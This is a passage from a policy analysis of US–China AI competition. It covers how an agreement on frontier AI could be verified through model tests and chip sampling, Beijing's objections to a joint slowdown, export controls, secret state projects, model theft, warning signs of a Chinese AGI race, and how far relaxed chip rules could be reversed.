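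Both governments also have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, because a terrorist with a new virus threatens Shanghai as much as Chicago. Each would promise to test models for biological and hacking capabilities, and to stop developers from releasing the weights of any that were too dangerous. Compliance would be unusually easy to check because anyone can download an open-weight model. American testers can examine Chinese releases without permission, as CAISI already does, and Chinese testers can examine American ones. The two sides would need to agree on a danger threshold, but they could compare scores without exchanging the most sensitive test questions. Checking whether labs protect unreleased weights from theft would be much harder, because a lab would weaken its defenses by explaining them to a foreign government.

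Human control of nuclear decisions, by contrast, is easy to promise but nearly impossible to verify. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country will let the other inspect its command software. Even an inspection might not show whether people are in control, because an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision without really controlling it. The two militaries could describe their procedures to each other and discuss how long a human decision should take, but the agreement would rest mostly on self-interest. Leaders rarely want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and a country that did so would gain little, so weak verification is tolerable here, though it wouldn't be for AGI.

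Safety testing lies somewhere between these. The two countries could begin by running the same tests on the same open-weight model and comparing the results. If the results match, each country has some reason to believe the other's results for models it can't examine. A lab could also publish a short code computed from the tested model's weights, which would change if anybody altered them. Inspectors could later use the code to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed. They would need another way to find a stronger model that the lab had never submitted.

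China's AI Safety and Development Association could be a partner for such work. China presents the association, which started in February 2025, as a counterpart to foreign governments' AI safety institutes, and it has called for international cooperation to prevent serious risks. But the international network of safety institutes does not include Chinese institutions, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke pointed out in The Wire China. They see strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks. A joint test of one open-weight model would be a way to find out whether they are right, and it would take few resources.

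### Checking a limit on the frontier itself

An agreement to slow down or stop frontier development is the only kind that would stop a race, but it is far harder to verify than other kinds. Inspectors would have to know how many chips each country has, where they are and how the country is using them.

Satellites can find large data centers but can't show what the chips inside are computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the model they were training, and the owner would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the declared training produces those fingerprints.

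Random sampling reduces the number of chips that inspectors need to examine. Suppose a secret project uses 5% of a country's registered chips. If inspectors examine 59 chips at random, they have about a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of missing the project, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. If the project uses only 1% of the chips, they need to examine about 300 to keep the same odds. This assumes that inspectors can tell what each chip has been doing, and engineers would first have to show that this is possible.

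The larger difficulty is unregistered chips. At the top of Epoch AI's estimated range, China has more smuggled compute than all the compute at Colossus 2. Inspecting a sample of declared chips would not reveal a project that ran on undeclared ones. Beijing would also have to admit how much it had smuggled, perhaps in return for an amnesty. As developers learn to train strong models with less compute, smaller hidden projects become dangerous, so a system that reliably caught cheating in its first year might not in its fifth.

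Inspection also has to be mutual. American companies would have to let Chinese-approved inspectors near their most valuable secrets, which they might reject even if Beijing accepted the same terms. Washington would learn more from a Chinese offer to accept inspectors than from any speech, since a constrained China would have the most to hide. It would learn less from a refusal, because an uninterested China might also refuse, to keep out spies.

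### Why Beijing might say no

Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown that kept the chip controls in place, and China responded officially within two days. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". But The News International attributes the response to the foreign ministry, whose spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The quotations differ, so both ministries may have spoken.

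The state-run newspaper Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei is trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. China could find the offer unattractive for either reason even if it is not racing to AGI.

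The arithmetic supports their view. In the earlier example, China gained up to three months on the United States during a three-month American pause. If both countries pause, the American lead stays the same. A country that is behind should therefore welcome an American pause but expect a joint pause to keep it behind. It would agree to a joint pause only if it feared the technology or got something in return.

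China has reacted this way before. In 1963 it denounced a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a scheme to preserve the existing powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It accepted limits once it had most of what it wanted, joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992 and ending its nuclear testing in 1996, after 45 tests.

A ceiling on capability would be better for China than a pause, because Chinese labs could keep working until they reached it. But American labs would have to stop there while Chinese labs caught up. Washington might accept that if it thought anything above the ceiling was too dangerous for anyone to build, but not if it thought a lead was the only thing keeping the United States safe.

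China also has less to give up. If it is uninterested in AGI, its promise gives Washington only what it would have had anyway, while American labs would be giving up work they badly want to do. Senators would question what the United States gained, which is protection against Beijing changing its mind. On the earlier scale, where failing to answer a Chinese race counts as a loss of 10 for the United States, a treaty that cut the chance of such a race from 15% to 5% would be worth 1. That might justify a modest concession, but hardly a permanent halt.

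If Washington offered China a lot in exchange for restraint, the offer could backfire. A Chinese government with no wish to race might announce a giant AGI project to trade it away. It could then find that the companies and officials in charge of the project didn't want to cancel it.

### Export controls at the negotiating table

Chinese officials and scholars regularly cite export controls as a reason for distrust. Qing Yuan blames the controls for slowing cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. In his July speech, which *People's Daily* quoted in August, Xi asked countries to keep AI under human control and, almost immediately afterward, to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing finds it ironic that Washington asks for cooperation while limiting the compute that would make it possible.

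The controls also have practical effects on the talks. The Commerce Department has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention this as one complication for bilateral cooperation, because the academy is the kind of institution that would take part in joint safety work.

But the controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, the date of the *Qiushi* article, and Xi still met Trump three days later. The controls may have limited what the talks achieved, but it is hard to tell, since Trump didn't want much regulation either.

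Whether the chip controls are worth the resentment they cause depends again on China's ranking. If China is constrained, a shortage of chips is what keeps it from racing, and Washington would be foolish to lift the controls in exchange for a treaty it couldn't verify. If China is uninterested, there is no race to prevent and the controls make reassurance harder, although they may still be justified on military grounds. A conditional China might read them as a sign that the United States intends to race and win. Washington could reduce that risk by saying which controls it would relax in exchange for which inspections. For example, it might let Chinese buyers have more chips if every chip reported its location and kept a record that inspectors could sample. This would be safer than trading chips for a promise, because verification would improve as sales grew.

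### Why start before there is a race

RAND researchers have studied how the United States and China could avoid an unwanted war over AGI. They think that AGI in either country's hands could raise the risk of conflict but could also give both governments reasons to cooperate. Some cooperation, they believe, would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. They say it will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" that should start right away.

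RAND's researchers have a high-stakes race in mind, but the case for starting early is stronger if the race hasn't begun. A conditional China hasn't yet reacted to an American project, so there is no Chinese project to dismantle. A constrained China can't yet cheat on a large scale, so inspectors have time to practice while their mistakes would do little harm. The number of unregistered chips also grows every year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output alone will add more than 40% to the compute China had at the end of 2025. Starting a register in 2027 rather than 2030 would therefore leave far fewer old chips to trace.

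Beijing may not share this sense of urgency. Officials who think AGI is decades away have little reason to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers now, and RAND's game models suggest that cooperation is most stable when governments think AGI's downsides outweigh the advantage of building it first. These officials would more readily accept incident warnings and tests of open-weight models, which would be useful even if nobody ever built AGI. Such measures would also produce a record of whether each government reports honestly, which negotiators would need before trying to limit frontier AI development.

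## What if the assessment of China is wrong?

The United States could misjudge China in two ways. It could relax while China is racing, or shortly before China starts, and lose its lead. Or it could race when China isn't racing, which adds danger without any benefit and may provoke China into racing. The break-even calculation compares these mistakes at a single moment. It leaves out how long each mistake would last and how much of the damage Washington could repair.

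### Relaxing too much and racing for nothing

If the United States relaxed too much, Americans and their allies would suffer most of the harm, with Taiwan perhaps suffering more than anyone. The harm might be permanent if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise the United States could recover, though recovering would require sacrifices.

The mistake might become clear quickly, because a giant new data center would reveal a Chinese AGI project within months. But the most dangerous kind of project, in which China used its best AI only inside one organization, for instance to do AI research, could take the longest to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that restricting AI to internal use could delay the wider effects that outsiders would notice.

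If the United States raced to build AGI when China was not trying to, everyone would share the risk of an accident, including people in countries with no AI labs. American taxpayers might also pay for a crash program, with the contracts going to the labs. The mistake might never become apparent. If China stayed out of the race, supporters of the program could say that American speed had discouraged it. If China joined, they could say they had been right, even though, as Rendall and colleagues warn, talk of a race may itself make China feel compelled to join one. Congress could cancel the American program in its next budget, but it couldn't undo an accident or end a Chinese program started in response.

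Officials also risk more by underestimating China's pursuit of AGI than by overestimating it. Anyone who missed a Chinese AGI project would spend years explaining the failure to Congress, while few officials lost their careers for overestimating the Soviet missile force in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Agencies that report on China therefore have a reason to overestimate that pursuit.

For a government that has relaxed too much, the damage grows until it notices and responds:

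lead lost = months of lead lost per month × (months to notice + months to respond)

In the earlier example of a pivot, China gained half a month on the United States every month. If Washington took six months to notice the pivot and another four to respond, the United States would lose five months of lead, nearly all it has. If better intelligence let Washington notice in three months, the loss would be 3.5 months. The difference of a month and a half is as much as the United States would lose by pausing for six weeks if Chinese labs copied nothing. How much warning Washington gets depends on how the assessment is wrong.

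### A secret state project

A secret project would need chips that outsiders can't trace, and China probably has enough of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. A Fortune commentary in ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) alleges that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. If that is true, it would be about 290,000 chips at $35,000 each.

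The chips for a large secret project would be harder to hide than to own. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needs of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Hiding a project of that size would therefore mean splitting it among 10 to 13 small sites, and one the size of Colossus 2 would need well over a hundred.

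Beijing could also hide chips inside factories that already use a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) assumes the factory must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, because a bigger share would stand out. The largest hidden group in the paper, 2,048 chips, would use about 2.7 megawatts and need a factory that uses 13 megawatts. Hiding 100,000 chips this way would take 49 such factories. The paper counts possible hiding places only in the United States, but China probably has more of them because it has much more heavy industry.

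The satellite limit will also become less useful. The amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so in three years a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s. A project could also generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

The people working on a secret AGI project are harder to hide than its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblowers and other human sources would remain useful even against a project scattered across many sites, because it would involve many accomplices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies watch for researchers who suddenly change their behavior and for companies that look like fronts.

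In 2024 xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 chips in 122 days. A government working quickly could perhaps equip a dozen small sites in six months to a year, and would then need at least as long for research and training, so one to two years is a reasonable guess for a first strong model. But the project would have about a twelfth of Colossus 2's compute, spread over many sites, so it could overtake American labs only with a training method that needed much less compute. The project would also be hard to expand. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today, so more chips would have to come from known producers or smugglers.

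### AGI from a private company

A Chinese company might reach AGI even if no one in Beijing has decided to pursue it. According to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, AGI has been Zhipu's long-term goal since its founding, and the company has its own internal definition of the term. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports.

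ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes AGI research in China as a bottom-up movement. Many of the scientists involved think human-level AI will have to learn from the physical world. ChinaTalk also points out that the new five-year plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, so the plan's clause on "general AI" is less likely to mean only AI that can do several kinds of task.

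If AI has to learn from the physical world, adoption and the pursuit of AGI are hard to tell apart. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* examines projects whose developers expect AGI to emerge from data on the whole of human activity, with each real use improving the system. If they are right, a city that puts AI into its hospitals and factories is also doing AGI research, and analysts who count only large training clusters would miss it. China could then be "obsessed with state control and adoption", as VandeHei described it, and still be pursuing AGI. Nobody has shown that this approach works, and there is no good basis for guessing how long it would take.

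It is easier to estimate when a Chinese company might build AGI using the usual approach. If an American lab built it first, a Chinese company might follow about seven months later, the average lag so far, or well over a year later if the last step needed far more compute than Chinese companies have. To build AGI before American labs, a Chinese company would need an idea that they had missed.

This kind of surprise would come without a prior decision in Beijing, so spies looking for such a decision would find nothing. Regular tests of Chinese models, like CAISI's, would give better warning, though testers can examine only the models that companies release. If a company succeeded, Beijing would probably learn of it before Washington did and could take control of the company very quickly.

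### A pivot after an American breakthrough

An American breakthrough might make China start racing "overnight", as Sullivan and Feldman expect, but results would take much longer. Stalin ordered a crash program within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, and his scientists were working from stolen details of an American bomb. They still took four years to test a copy, largely because they first had to find uranium and build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium. China would also start out knowing that its goal was reachable, but it too would have to wait for materials, mainly chips.

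Beijing could bring its best researchers together within weeks and pool existing chips within months, but new data centers and enough advanced memory would take years, however much money it spent. American planners should therefore allow for a serious effort with pooled chips after six to 12 months and a much larger one after two or three years.

Washington could prepare for this better than for the other failures, because an American lab would know about its own breakthrough first. If the lab told the government a month before announcing the breakthrough, officials could tighten security, get ready to cut off rented chips and decide what to tell Beijing. Such notice requires a channel that companies trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which reports on a forum of about 80 officials, researchers and others, includes such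 a channel among its policy options. What Washington tells Beijing may matter as much as the precautions, since a sudden cutoff on the day of the announcement could confirm China's worst fears.

### A stolen model

Theft would be the fastest of the four. Zhipu moved one of its own models onto Chinese chips in two weeks, so Chinese engineers could perhaps get a stolen American model running in a month or two.

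Hardware would still limit what China could do with the stolen model. Suppose each country ran the same AGI on all the compute it had added since 2022. The United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. If the copies worked on AI research, American labs would probably pull ahead again, and the stolen model would soon be out of date. Having more copies would protect the United States much less against a cyberattack, because a single copy might find the flaw that lets the attackers in.

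Theft could also go unnoticed, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. Washington therefore can't rely on responding after a theft. Besides protecting the weights, it could plan as if China might obtain each new model within months. American hospitals, banks and power companies would then use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before China could exploit them.

### Warning signs and how they mislead

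One traditional sign of a secret project has already appeared. In late September, Bloomberg reported that China had widened its travel limits on leading AI specialists at private companies. According to a summary by the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026), some executives' spouses and children now need official approval even for short trips abroad. Some leading staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed it since earlier in the year. The limits are not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes wider rules, in force since September 15, that let officials stop people judged a danger to China's industrial or technological security from leaving.

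Rendall and colleagues cite the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race as a reason to doubt that an AI race is under way. The travel limits and October's draft export rules weaken that argument somewhat, but China may only want to stop its talent and technology from leaving. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports that Beijing forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus.

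A sign is useful only if a China that was racing would be much more likely to show it than a China that wasn't. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China is racing at 15%. If travel limits are 90% likely in a racing China and 60% likely otherwise, seeing them should raise the estimate only to 21%:

0.15 × 0.9 ÷ (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.6) = 0.21

If a large transfer of chips to one lab is 60% likely when China is racing to build AGI and 5% likely when it isn't, seeing such a transfer should raise the estimated chance that China is racing from about 15% to 68%. These percentages are invented, but some signs probably are stronger evidence than others. Several weak signs together are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a general tightening of security could lead to travel limits, secrecy and officials inside labs all at once.

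| Warning sign | What it would show | How it could mislead | Response to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gathered in few hands | Someone wants a very large training run | Beijing may be tidying up under-used data centers, or a cloud company may be growing | An order cutting off rented chips, and more frequent satellite checks |
| State takeover of a lab | Beijing wants to direct the research | The lab may be in debt or in trouble over data or censorship | Questions through the AI dialogue, and new tests of the lab's models |
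| Travel limits on researchers | Beijing considers them strategic assets | It may only fear losing them to American companies | Faster visas for researchers who can leave, and a closer watch on where the others work |
| Secrecy about methods | Labs have found something worth hiding | They may be protecting profits, obeying export rules or preventing misuse | Tests of any model that outsiders can use, and more effort to find human sources |
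| Budget changes | AGI is gaining priority over adoption | Officials may relabel old programs, and secret spending won't appear | A check on whether orders for chips and power equipment are rising too |

Expensive responses should wait for a sign that is hard to explain unless China is pursuing AGI. In most cases, that sign would involve chips. Officials should choose the thresholds for responding beforehand, because waiting is harder in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists suggests observable signposts for AI capabilities, regular war games and a coordination center modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. That center could also keep a list of Chinese warning signs and the orders to issue if they appear.

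The center would also need a unit to challenge its conclusions. Israeli military intelligence set up such a unit after the surprise attack of 1973. An American version should be free to argue against the majority of analysts, whether they believe China is racing or doubt it. It should also look for reassuring signs, such as chips that stay scattered and labs that keep publishing their methods, because otherwise the estimated likelihood that China is racing will only go up.

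### What Washington could take back

Some measures are worth having whether or not China is racing to build AGI, including security at the labs, tests of American and Chinese models, intelligence on Chinese AI, a reliable channel for incident warnings, more electricity and rehearsed crisis plans. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' forum called this kind of preparation "no-regrets". That is slightly too generous, because isolated networks slow researchers down and a power plant that nobody needs wastes money.

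Other policies are easy to reverse, so Washington can adopt them without being nearly certain about China. As soon as a warning sign appeared, it could end a pause that needs monthly renewal or a waiting period before companies use new models for research. It can also tighten chip rules quickly. The government filed its rule on remote access on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster. It could take effect before the public had commented because the Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule. Officials needed additional time to write the rule before filing it, which is a good reason to draft the next one now.

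Courts could also slow a reversal. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, written before the November rule, explains that export controls on selling chips do not clearly cover renting them. A data center that suddenly lost its Chinese customers might sue on those grounds. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House has passed a bill that would cover remote access. If the Senate passed it too, a quick cutoff would be easier to defend in court.

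Once Washington lets companies sell chips to China or release a powerful model's weights, it can't take the chips or weights back. Selling chipmaking machines is worse, since each one helps make new chips for years. Tough policies can be just as permanent. If the president announced a Manhattan Project for AGI and canceled it a year later, Beijing might keep the program it had started in response, so the toughest option is not automatically the safest. Permanent steps need stronger evidence about China than temporary ones do, and Washington should take them gradually where possible.

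### How much of a relaxed chip rule could Washington recall?

Suppose Washington lets Chinese companies buy 40,000 H200s a month and add another 40,000 a month to the number they rent abroad, and Beijing approves. After a year, China starts racing to build AGI.

In a slow American response, Washington notices after six months, stops new sales and rentals at once, and gives data centers 90 days to cut off their Chinese customers. In a quick response, it notices after two months and cuts everything off immediately.

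| | Slow response | Quick response |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, which stay in China | 720,000 | 560,000 |
| Rented chips that Chinese companies lose | 720,000 | 560,000 |
| Work done on rented chips after the pivot, in months of Colossus 2's full capacity | 4.8 | 0.9 |

In both cases Washington can recall half the chips. The 720,000 that stay in China after a slow response would add about 36% to the compute China had at the end of 2025. That would help China considerably, but they would equal only about 3% of Nvidia's output for 2026, so China would still have less compute than the United States. Washington could refuse repairs and software updates, but the chips would keep working for years.

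Even if Washington cuts off rented chips, Chinese labs keep any model they have already trained on them, as the last row of the table shows. Nearly five months on a site the size of the world's largest is enough for a serious training run. Whether China owns or rents the chips makes no difference until Washington cuts off access, so a slow response loses much of the advantage of renting.

A better version of the relaxed rule would allow more renting and less selling, partly because the policy on H200 sales is hard to enforce, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns. Rental contracts could let suppliers end service within a week of a government order, avoiding the 90-day delay. Washington would also need to know whom to cut off. The November rule helps because, as Tang explains, it requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China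 to identify their end users.

If China pivoted to AGI, it could also use chips that have already left American control. For example, the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong need only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, so American planners should count them as already China's.
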